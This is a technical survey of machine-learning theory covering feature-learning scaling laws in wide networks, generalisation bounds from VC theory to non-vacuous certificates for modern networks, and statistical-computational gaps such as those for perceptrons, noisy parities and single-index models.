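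The evidence here is weaker than for one hidden layer. Most simulations of targets with up to three hidden layers used only 50 inputs, and two of the points for three hidden layers used 30, because the sampler didn't move from its starting point in larger networks. For four and five hidden layers there are only theoretical curves.

### Hidden units of unequal importance

In the theory so far, all the readout weights have a similar size, so each hidden unit contributes a tiny share of the output. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) allows some units to matter much more than others. It covers networks with one hidden layer and activations with no quadratic part. The error is again the squared difference from the teacher's noise-free output.

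They look at one hidden unit at a time. From the point of view of unit i, everything that the student doesn't know about the other units acts as extra label noise. If the squared readout weights add up to 1, the unit has a signal-to-noise ratio of

(n/d) × aᵢ² / (label noise variance + error)

The best student can learn the unit only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. Learning one unit lowers the error, which raises the ratio for all the other units.

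The threshold exists because partial knowledge of a unit's weights helps so little. For a purely cubic activation, the benefit of an overlap q is proportional to q³, while the penalty for determining the weights that well grows roughly as q²/2 when q is small, so the penalty outweighs the benefit at small overlaps. Solving the researchers' equation for a cubic activation with variance 1 gives a threshold of 1.46, at which the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.65.

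Each learnable unit has d weights to estimate and adds an error of order d/n. Each unit below the threshold adds an error of order aᵢ², since the student misses it entirely. If the readout weights fall off quickly enough with rank, the total is

error of order (number of learnable units) × d/n

If the readout weight of the unit ranked i is proportional to 1/i, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error. The table gives solutions of Nguyen and Barbier's equations for a cubic teacher with 1,000 hidden units and label noise as large as the teacher's output.

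| Examples per input (n/d) | Learnable hidden units | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 0.116 |
| 800 | 17 | 0.057 |
| 3,200 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 12,800 | 72 | 0.014 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.00010 |
| 40 million | 1,000 | 0.000025 |

The last unit supplies less than a millionth of the output's variance, so it becomes learnable at about 2.4 million examples per input. After that, more data only make the estimates more precise, and quadrupling the number of examples cuts the error to a quarter.

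If the readout weight of the i-th unit falls as 1/i^β, with β above ½, the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(1/(2β) − 1) until the student has learnt every unit, and as 1/n afterwards. When n is proportional to d², the error doesn't shrink as the network grows if all units are about equally important, but it shrinks as 1/d if only a handful matter.

Nguyen and Barbier credit earlier work on narrower teachers with finding the same exponents. They add an exact equation for each unit at widths proportional to d. The equation isn't a theorem, because its derivation assumes that the noise from the other units is Gaussian and that different units barely overlap. They proved the second assumption only for equal readout weights. For readout weights of similar size, the equations agree with the 2025 theory, which uses a different method.

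Simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units also match the predicted errors and overlaps. They don't test the predicted number of learnable units, because the researchers started the sampler with those units already set to the teacher's weights.

They also adapted the 2025 formula to targets with two hidden layers. The student learns only the simplest parts of the target until n is on the order of the first layer's width times d. After that, the error falls as 1/n, whatever the readout weights.

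How far the scaling laws apply outside the model depends on whether real tasks consist of features whose importance falls as a power of their rank. Nguyen and Barbier mention that word frequencies fall this way, but they acknowledge that frequency doesn't measure a feature's importance to a task.

### Students of different widths

The theory suggests that a student network should have no more hidden units than the data can support, because any extra units will fit noise. To test this, Nguyen and Barbier trained networks with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. The teacher was a tanh(2u) network with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and readout weights proportional to 1/i, and the students had between 10 and 100 hidden units.

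With 40,000 examples, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. For a given amount of data, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the student's width up to a critical width, and rose beyond it. The error fell because a student with k hidden units learns roughly k of the teacher's units and misses the rest, whose squared readout weights add up to about 1/k.

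The rise comes from the training method. The Bayes-optimal student is as wide as the teacher and doesn't overfit, because it averages over all the weights consistent with the data. Adam finds a single set of weights, with arbitrary values for the units that the data don't determine.

When the students' width was close to the theoretical number of learnable units, their error fell with the two predicted exponents, −½ at first and −1 later. With the most data, the curve flattened slightly because the students missed about 5% of the teacher's units, all among the weakest. The experiments can't show whether any fast algorithm would also miss these units or whether longer or better-tuned training would have found them.

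## Generalisation bounds for every algorithm and for one

The limits so far are mostly lower bounds on the error. A generalisation bound is an upper bound, equal to the training error plus an allowance for the generalisation gap. For a large neural network, the textbook allowance comes to several thousand per cent. Theorists have spent years looking for a better one, and in the process have proved that certain kinds of bound can't be accurate for every algorithm.

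### From one classifier to a whole class

Hoeffding's inequality is the bound given in the opening section: the probability that a predictor's training error differs from its population error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). It applies to a predictor fixed before any data arrive, because its training error is then an average of n independent draws.

The inequality doesn't hold for a classifier that someone picked because it did well on those same examples. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, each has about a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, so about eleven of them will. Someone picked for having the best record will still be wrong about half the time on later flips.

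The union bound deals with this by brute force, adding up the chances for all k classifiers on a list as in the opening section. Setting the total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all k classifiers at once,

gap ≤ √[(ln k + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.014 for one classifier, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million.

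The class of all straight-line boundaries in the plane has infinitely many members, so ln k is infinite. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got round this by comparing the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labellings of those 2n inputs then matter, and a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2en/d)^d of them (here e is 2.718, and 2n must be at least d). The bound becomes

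gap ≤ √[8 × (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

For straight lines, d is 3, and the allowance is 0.16 with 10,000 examples and 0.02 with a million.

### Far more weights than examples

ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(374 million) different networks, and ln k is about 260 million. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so the formula for a finite class gives an upper bound of 51 on the gap, although no gap can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require 13 billion images.

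The VC version does no better, because the VC dimension d of such networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Once d reaches 2n, the class may be able to label the 2n inputs in every possible way, and the allowance is above 3 for every n. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard image networks with the usual settings. The networks reached zero training error, but their error on new images was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Any bound that covers every network of that architecture on every distribution must therefore allow for a gap of 0.9 between training and test error, and a better proof can't change that. Trained on the true labels, the same architectures also fit the training set almost perfectly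 but have a far smaller gap. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### Counting only what the algorithm produces

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't produce the label-memorising networks when the labels are real, so a bound could perhaps leave them out. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tried the smallest class that a uniform bound could use, containing only the predictors that the algorithm outputs on typical data sets from one distribution. They found a case where even this class gives a useless bound.

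A simplified version has a linear classifier whose inputs consist of one informative signal and thousands of coordinates of random noise. On each training example, the signal adds 1 to the score for the correct label, and the noise, which the classifier has memorised, adds 3. On a fresh example the memorised noise contributes almost nothing, so the score is about 1 and the answer is right. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone, the altered data set is just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But every score on it is 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of a typical classifier and a typical data set, so it must allow a gap close to 1, although the classifier's actual gap is close to zero.

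In this example the misleading training error is too high, while the usual worry is that it is too low. The example would not rule out a bound that only limited how far the population error can exceed the training error, but the usual proofs cover both directions. Gastpar and colleagues also point out that the argument applies only to bounds based on uniform convergence, and that its proof covers a single artificial neuron with Gaussian data and one version of gradient descent.

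### Estimating the error from the data and the predictor

Many newer bounds use other properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how much perturbing them changes its loss. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen in 2020, and none was accurate in every case. Gastpar and colleagues asked whether any such bound could be accurate in every case.

A class of predictors is called estimable with accuracy ε if some function of the training set and the resulting predictor is within ε of the population error with high probability. The same function must work for every training algorithm and every distribution whose labels match a member of the class. If the labels are noise-free, a bound that is close to the truth for all algorithms and distributions exists exactly when the class is estimable. The analysis also covers "overparameterised" settings, defined as those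 with too few examples for any algorithm to learn every distribution in a given collection.

Take 1,000 photographs, all equally likely, and a class that can label them yes or no in every possible way, so that its VC dimension is 1,000. A learner sees 500 examples and outputs a predictor h that fits them. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The true labels are exactly those of h, and the algorithm has a built-in preference for h. The population error is 0.
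- The algorithm picked h at random from all the labellings that fit. At least 500 photographs are unseen, and h is wrong on about half of them, so the population error is at least about 0.25.

The training set and the predictor are the same in both cases, so any function of the two returns the same estimate, which is off by at least 0.125 in one of the cases. In general, for a class of large VC dimension d and n ≤ d/2 examples, the estimate is off by at least about (d − n)/(4d), which is at least 1/8.

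Gastpar and colleagues show that these failures occur in at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They arise because estimators face a trade-off between two groups of algorithms. An estimator that always answers 0.25, for example, is roughly right for typical algorithms that fit the data but fails for all those that happen to be biased towards the truth. The theorem shows that every estimator fails in at least about half of the cases in one of these two groups.

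The proof averages over all labellings of the photographs, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, so it is open to the same objection that real labels aren't random. Gastpar and colleagues accept that a bound can be accurate if it comes with a stated list of "nice" distributions, but argue that most published bounds have no such list. A bound that holds for every distribution must also cover the random labellings, so it has to be large even where the actual error is small.

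### When the estimator also knows the algorithm

Estimating the population error can be trivial when the algorithm is known. If the algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same predictor, the training error is an accurate estimate of the population error, by Hoeffding's inequality, but the algorithm learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If an algorithm learns some targets well from few examples, its error on other targets must be hard to estimate.

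Their main example is parity functions. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose the inputs have three bits and the learner has two examples, 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. The hidden subset must contain the first bit but not the second, and it may contain the third. A learner that prefers parities without the third bit chooses the subset containing only the first bit. Its error is 0 if that subset is correct and 0.5 if the hidden subset also contains the third bit. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them is off by at least 0.25 in one case.

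Gastpar and colleagues show that, for parities on any number of bits d and algorithms with a bias of this kind, every estimator given at most d − 1 examples is off by 0.25 or more at least 14% of the time. This rises to at least 32% if the algorithm doesn't use randomness and has at least six examples. The result is stronger with more labels. With eleven, the corresponding functions disagree on 10 out of 11 inputs, so the error is either 0 or 0.91. Every estimator is then off by about 0.45 more than 40% of the time, which is hardly better than choosing between 0 and 0.91 by tossing a coin.

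Gastpar and colleagues point out that ordinary networks can represent parities, and that gradient descent provably learns suitable subsets of them with certain specially built architectures. The theorem is therefore relevant to some networks, but these results do not show that networks trained on photographs behave this way.

### How far the impossibility reaches

Gastpar and colleagues note that their theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and distribution. They grant that a reader may think their definition of an overparameterised setting doesn't fit the cases of interest, or that a bound can be useful without being accurate everywhere. They leave open which published bounds the first theorem covers, though they would include most bounds based on weight sizes.

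The most obvious reply is that anyone can measure the error by testing. If 10,000 examples stay out of training, the predictor does not depend on them, and Hoeffding's inequality puts its population error within 1.4 percentage points of its error on them, with 95% confidence. Gastpar and colleagues agree, but they regard this as a measurement made afterwards that gives little insight into why an algorithm works. As *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) notes, testing also uses up data that could have gone into training, and someone who adjusts the algorithm after seeing the result strictly needs a new test set.

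In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) then looked for algorithms that do have tight bounds. They studied algorithms that always output a function from some favoured set when one fits the data. For every class of large VC dimension d, and for up to √d/10 examples, there is a favoured set for which every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. This covers only very small data sets, since a VC dimension of 10 million gives a limit of 316 examples. Whether the result holds between √d/10 and d examples is still open.

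They also proved that a sufficiently stable algorithm, one whose loss hardly changes when several examples are removed, does have an accurate bound. To obtain it, one can remove some examples, train on the rest and test on those removed. Stability ensures that the predictor trained on all the examples has nearly the same error.

The paper ends by relating accurate bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which measures how much the error still varies once the data set is known. If each distribution in a collection is equally likely, then by the posterior-mean argument used for the Bayes-optimal error, the best estimate of the algorithm's error is its average over the distributions that could have produced the data. The expected squared mistake of this estimate is the conditional variance. In the three-bit example, the error is 0 or 0.5 with equal chances, so the variance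 is 1/16 and the typical mistake is 1/4. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes the result as an exact criterion, while Gastpar and colleagues still list in their slides the open question of whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient.

### Stability

The older meaning of stability concerns the effect of a single training example. Ebtekar and colleagues give the most common definition, in which an algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example from any training set changes the algorithm's expected loss on any input and label by at most β.

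A small β limits the gap. Swapping one training example for a fresh one amounts to one removal and one addition, so the loss on the original example changes by at most 2β. The new predictor was not trained on the original example, so its expected loss on that example is the population error. The same holds for every training example, so the expected gap is at most 2β.

For instance, suppose an algorithm predicts numbers between 0 and 1 using the average of the n numbers it has seen, and its error is measured by squared loss. Removing one number moves the average by at most 1/n and changes the loss by at most 2/n. With 10,000 numbers, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 0.0004.

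In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if it doesn't run for too long. They compared two runs with the same starting weights and the same random order, on data sets of n examples that differ in only one. The runs are identical until they reach that example, which happens with probability 1/n at each step. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small, the other steps never push the two runs further apart. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and without convexity the guarantee gets worse much faster as training goes on.

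The swapping argument limits the average gap, but for a loss between 0 and 1 the gap is also at most of order β + 1/√n with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that this order can't be improved for uniformly stable algorithms in general. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) sharpens the 1/√n part by using the variance of the loss, which is at most R(1 − R) for a classifier with error R. At an error of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, compared with a maximum of 0.5.

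Uniform stability is too strict a requirement for a classifier that fits every training set perfectly. When one example is removed, the classifier's answer at that input can no longer depend on the missing label, so for at least one of two possible labels its expected loss there is ½ or more. The loss was 0 with the example included, so the stability parameter β is at least ½, even if the algorithm is never trained on random labels in practice. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, criticise such definitions more generally for counting every possible data set, however unlikely. Weaker definitions and other losses may still work, and *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) looks for conditions under which networks that fit their data exactly are stable.

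### Information about the training set

Xu and Raginsky replaced the worst case with an average over the actual data distribution. If a predictor were independent of the training set, its expected gap would be zero. The more it depends on the training set, the larger the gap can be, and mutual information measures that dependence. For a loss between 0 and 1, their 2017 theorem gives

expected gap ≤ √[I(training set; predictor) / (2n)]

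The proof compares the real situation with one in which the predictor comes from an unrelated training set. A standard inequality for KL divergence shows that, for any positive number λ,

λ × expected gap ≤ I + ln(average of e^(λ × gap) in the unrelated situation)

In the unrelated situation, the gap is an average of n independent terms, so the last part is at most λ²/(8n). The best λ is √(8nI), which gives the theorem.

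With 10,000 examples, a predictor that holds 200 nats (289 bits) of information about its training set has an expected gap of at most 0.1. A network that memorises random labels for all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 holds at least 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000 nats. The bound is at least 1.07, which is consistent with the actual gap of 0.9. A predictor chosen from a list of k can't hold more than ln k nats, so the theorem recovers the bound for a finite class, except for the confidence term.

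Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real network, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. It can also be infinite for algorithms with a small gap. For example, the average of 10,000 continuous numbers has infinitely many digits, all determined by the data, but by a stability argument its gap is at most 0.0004. Frey and colleagues study a similar example and repair the bound by splitting the data into blocks. The average is still uncertain given only one block, so the information about each block is finite. Their bound limits only the average gap, and they prove that a comparable bound that holds with high probability is impossible in general.

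### Priors over predictors and short descriptions

PAC-Bayes bounds can be computed from the training data. Before seeing any data, the theorist chooses a distribution P over predictors, called a prior, which needn't reflect anyone's beliefs. Training then produces another distribution Q, and the learner makes each prediction with a random draw from Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

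average gap under Q ≤ √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The KL divergence increases the allowance as the distribution over weights moves away from the prior. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, a trained weight that has to be close to 1, give or take 0.1, adds 2.3 nats to the divergence. A weight that could take any value without harm can keep its prior and adds nothing. With 50,000 images, the allowance for ResNet-18 is 0.15 if only 1,000 of its 11.7 million weights need this precision, and 16 if all of them do.

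Under a bell-curve prior, a single network with exact weights has an infinite KL divergence, so the theorem covers only networks with noise in their weights. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound of this kind for a modern-style network, a small one trained on handwritten digits. Extending such bounds to larger networks is hard. In the experiments of *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), the usual bounds for noisy weights exceed 100% at about 100,000 parameters.

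Compression bounds are a special case. The theorist fixes a code in advance, and a predictor whose code is C bits long gets a share of about 2^(−C) of the permitted probability of failure. The shares add up to at most 1, so a union bound with unequal shares covers every predictor that the code can describe:

gap ≤ √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The term 2 ln C accounts for specifying the length of the code. A predictor that fits into 1,000 bits has an allowance of 0.084 with 50,000 examples. This allowance doesn't depend on the size of the original network or on how the predictor was found. But the guarantee applies to the compressed predictor, not to the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives the example of a bound for the language model LLaMA 2, which covers versions with only two bits per weight and not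 the model that Meta released.

### Networks that train like linear models

Another approach analyses gradient descent itself, for networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training. The network's output is then almost a linear function of the changes in its weights, so training reduces to a classical method called kernel regression. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and is determined by the network at the start of training.

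In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network trained on n examples has a population error of at most about √[2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n], where y is the list of labels and K is the table of similarities between training inputs. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.05 if both labels are 1, and 20 if the labels are 1 and −1. Similar inputs tend to share a label when the labels are true but not when they are random, so the bound distinguishes the two cases that Zhang and colleagues made famous.

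This result requires a strong assumption about training. Zhao remarks that theorems of this type can explain why very wide networks converge but may not explain how networks learn features. The random-feature model in the previous section had the same limitation.

### The best certificates so far

Researchers now obtain bounds that aren't vacuous for unmodified networks by going through a simpler stand-in. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a surrogate for which a good bound exists and then count how often it disagrees with the target network on unlabelled data. The target's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. They tried several surrogates at 99% confidence:

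| Method | Handwritten digits (test error 0.50%) | CIFAR-10 (test error 5.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Noisy weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate trained on a few selected examples | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Earlier bound from a partition of the inputs | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Earlier bound from the size of the weights | about 3 × 10⁸ % | about 4 × 10²¹ % |

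The method with the lowest bounds uses the rest of the data as a test set for the surrogate. When the target is more accurate than the surrogate, the surrogate's mistakes tend to count twice, once as its own error and again as disagreements with the target. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has an error bound of 20%, and disagreement adds 15 percentage points, which gives a bound of 35% for the target. An ordinary test set of 10,000 images would certify an error of about 6.4% for the target.

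Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get better results with a similar idea in *Escaping Parameter Space*. Their stand-in gives each image the most common label among the stored images whose representations in the network are closest to its own. They divide the training data into five parts and, for each part, retrain the network on the other four. The bound adds up three rates: how often the stand-in errs on the part left out, how often it disagrees with the retrained network, and how often the retrained network disagrees with the final one. For a ResNet-50, it certifies an error of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their most accurate bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 8 percentage points above the test error.

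The three rates can also help explain the result. When Göring and colleagues trained a network so that images of the same class no longer had similar representations, it still fitted its training data perfectly but lost its ability to generalise.

The bounds are closest to the measured error when the representation comes from an existing pretrained model. Göring and colleagues used DINOv2, an image model pretrained by Meta, without further training. The certified classifier is the stand-in itself, and the data consist of reference images and a separate evaluation set.

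| Classifier on DINOv2 features | Measured error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 20.9% | 23.1% |

These are effectively test-set guarantees, and they are valid only if the pretraining data didn't include the images in question. Bounds that use only training data are still much further from the true error. The Dirichlet-process bound, for example, certifies an error of at most 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks whose test error is 0.8% to 1.0%.

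For language models, the results depend on how much of the model the bound has to cover. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) certifies a log loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where uniform guessing gives 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, uniform guessing gives 17.97 and the measured loss is 6.43. Such bounds aren't vacuous, but they barely rule out a model that has learned nothing about language.

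Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify only what fine-tuning adds. They froze Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and described the update from reinforcement learning with a very short code. A compression bound holds however the update was found, so they first trained a large update freely and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The usual bounds can't handle the randomness of sampled answers, so the researchers treated the random numbers as part of the input.

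In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy is 6% to 11% below the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy and 9% to 51% above the base model's. The first three domains have roughly 450,000 training problems each, and the penalty for the length of the encoded update is 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to less than a kilobyte. Database queries have 2.5 million problems and a smaller penalty. The guarantee requires that the base model be independent of these problems, but public collections of mathematics problems may well have been in its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown that such short updates work for models many times larger.

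### A floor and a ceiling for the same problem

A lower bound on error can show before training that no algorithm will reach the desired accuracy, but it depends on a prior or a class of targets that the data may not be able to confirm. An upper bound can show after training how large the resulting predictor's error might be. It usually needs no such assumption, but the examples must be drawn independently from the distribution the classifier will face, and the class, prior or code must be fixed before the learner sees those examples.

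A lower bound for every algorithm and an upper bound for one algorithm together determine the best achievable error only when they meet. They meet for the coin of unknown bias, whose minimax excess is known exactly. They are far apart for the earlier class of VC dimension 101, where the lower bound is 167 examples and the known guarantee needs about 90,000.

The gap is also wide for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The upper bound on its error is 12.4%, while estimates of the Bayes error for such images are close to zero and uncertain. Both good and mediocre image classifiers have error rates in this range, so telling them apart requires a test set.

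A lower bound on the error of every algorithm also limits how small an upper bound on the generalisation gap can be. In the tanh example, when there are as many training examples as inputs, no procedure has an average error below 0.289. A network that fits its noisy training labels exactly has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training error is at least 0.289 on average. No valid upper bound on that average gap can be smaller.

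## Whether practical training reaches the limits

A procedure that reaches one of these limits may be far too slow to run. Theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A statistical-computational gap is a range of sample sizes where learning is possible in principle but no known fast algorithm succeeds.

### A small gap in the perceptron

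The standard example is the earlier perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, which the best student learns perfectly from about 1.249 examples per weight. With 1,000 weights, that is about 1,249 examples, but a search for the right weights would have to cover 2^1000 combinations. The best known fast method, approximate message passing, needs about 1.493 examples per weight, or 1,493 in total.

Message passing keeps a running guess for every weight, between −1 and +1, and repeats three steps:

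1. For each example, it predicts the weighted sum from the current guesses and works out how uncertain that prediction is.
2. It compares the prediction with the label and calculates a correction.
3. For each weight, it combines the corrections from all the examples into one noisy reading and replaces the guess with the posterior mean given that reading.

Each prediction also subtracts a term for the previous correction, which stops a guess from reinforcing itself.

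For large problems, a short pair of equations predicts the overlap between the guesses and the teacher's weights after every round. Barbier and colleagues proved in 2017 that the overlaps at which this process can stop are exactly the stationary points of their formula for the Bayes-optimal error. The Bayes-optimal overlap is the stationary point with the highest value of the formula, but message passing starts at an overlap of zero and stops at the first stable one it reaches. With 1.4 examples per weight, it stops at about 0.79 although the best student has an overlap of 1. The lower stopping point disappears at 1.493. Solving the equations gives these errors on new inputs:

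| Examples per weight | Best possible student | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 0 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 0 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gap depends on the target. If most of the weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, there is no gap, and ordinary logistic regression comes very close to the optimum. The gap is wider for the teacher that answers "yes" when the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. Message passing does no better than guessing below 1.36 examples per weight and needs 1.566 for perfect prediction, while the best student needs only 1. Barbier and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers on this rule, and it learnt the rule only approximately, from far more examples.

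Other algorithms also have difficulty in this range. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, at least four heuristic methods solve the +1/−1 problem when the number of examples per weight is below about 1.0 or above about 1.5. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) studies the geometry behind this difficulty. Past a certain number of examples, the sets of weights that fit all the data have an "overlap gap", which means that groups of them can be very similar or very different but never in between. Stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change a little, fail when there is such a gap.

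A student is easier to find if it is allowed some training errors. Malatesta and colleagues calculated that dense regions of such students still exist at sample sizes where students that fit every example are unreachable. Their message-passing algorithm found students in these regions that generalised well, even where recovering the teacher and fitting every example are both hard. The gap therefore concerns perfect prediction, and a fast algorithm can still find a useful predictor where perfect prediction is hard.

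### Parities with noisy labels

The gap looks far larger for parity functions with noisy labels. As in the previous section, the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset are 1, but each label is wrong with some fixed probability, such as 10%.

Without noise, each example is a linear equation, and about 100 of them determine a hidden subset of 100 bits. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, finds the subset in a fraction of a second.

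With 10% noise, each label carries at most 0.531 bits, so no procedure can reliably identify the correct subset from fewer than about 188 examples. A search that compares all 2^100 subsets with the data needs only a few hundred examples, but at a billion billion subsets per second it would take about 40,000 years.

Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. A label that is wrong 10% of the time has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and the sum of t such labels has a correlation of 0.8^t with the true sum. For 20 equations the correlation is 0.0115, and recovering one bit takes about 7,500 independent sums of that length. Elimination typically adds about 50 equations per bit, so it would need billions of sums.

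In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to use shorter sums. Their algorithm sorts a huge set of examples by a block of bits, adds pairs that match on that block so that the block cancels, and repeats this for the next block. The running time and the number of examples it uses both grow as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, where n is the number of bits, while the minimum number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

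This had not changed by autumn 2026. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) still presents the 2003 algorithm, with the same running time, as its starting point for random noisy parities. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness result on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the hidden subset.

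### Arguing for hardness without a proof

That is an assumption because proving that no fast algorithm can succeed would also settle the P versus NP problem. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find the subset that best fits the noisy labels. Theorists therefore collect weaker evidence. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main kinds and where each has failed.

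A reduction shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another, for which people have long failed to find one. This is strong evidence that the first problem has no fast algorithm, but only as strong as the belief that the second has none.

The statistical query model gives an algorithm only averages of functions over the data, not single examples. An opponent may shift each average by about as much as sampling noise would. A gradient is such an average, so the model covers many training methods. To learn a parity, an algorithm could measure how well the labels agree with the parity of a guessed subset. The true average is zero for every wrong guess, however close, so each query rules out only one of the 2^100 subsets.

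But noise-free parities are also hard in the statistical query model, even though Gaussian elimination solves them by working on individual equations. Maleki and colleagues give an example of a similar gap without such algebra, for finding a hidden pattern in noisy four-dimensional arrays. If each side of the array has length p, statistical query algorithms need on the order of p³ samples for symmetric arrays, while a method based on eigenvalues needs about p². For p = 100, the difference is roughly a million samples versus ten thousand.

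The low-degree method uses polynomials of the data as stand-ins for fast algorithms. Theorists conjecture that if a problem has p unknowns and no polynomial of degree around log p does better than a constant guess, then no fast algorithm does either. The method has predicted the right threshold for many problems, but it too has exceptions, because some high-degree polynomials have extra structure that makes them quick to compute.

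Message passing gives more precise but narrower evidence. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) notes that message passing is optimal among first-order iterative methods, a class that includes many variants of gradient descent. Barbier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no fast algorithm that beats it in the hard range and tended to think there is none.

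All of this rests partly on a record of failed attempts, and AI systems are now adding to that record. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November, with results by one of its internal models. The papers concern lattice problems, which are related to noisy parities and underlie new encryption standards. One paper describes a better attack for quantum computers, which would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice encryption.

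### Two exponents and a barrier that fell

Some supposed barriers to learning have turned out to apply to only one training method. The clearest example is single-index models, in which the label depends on one weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs, y = g(w·x). In principle, on the order of d examples are enough to find the direction w.

The information exponent k of g is the degree of the lowest nonzero term in its Hermite expansion, not counting the constant. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² − 1, and 3 for z³ − 3z. When k is 3 or more, online gradient descent with squared loss, which uses each example once, needs about d^(k−1) examples, where d is the number of inputs. This is because a random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with w, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to that correlation to the power k − 1. With 1,000 inputs and k = 3, the correlation starts near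 0.03 and the useful part near 0.001, so learning z³ − 3z takes on the order of a million examples.

Using the labels differently removes the difficulty. The function z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so every example with a label above 2 has an input whose component along w is greater than 2. Averaging these inputs gives an estimate of w. With 1,000-dimensional inputs and 50,000 examples, about 1,140 labels are above 2, and the average has a correlation of about 0.93 with w.

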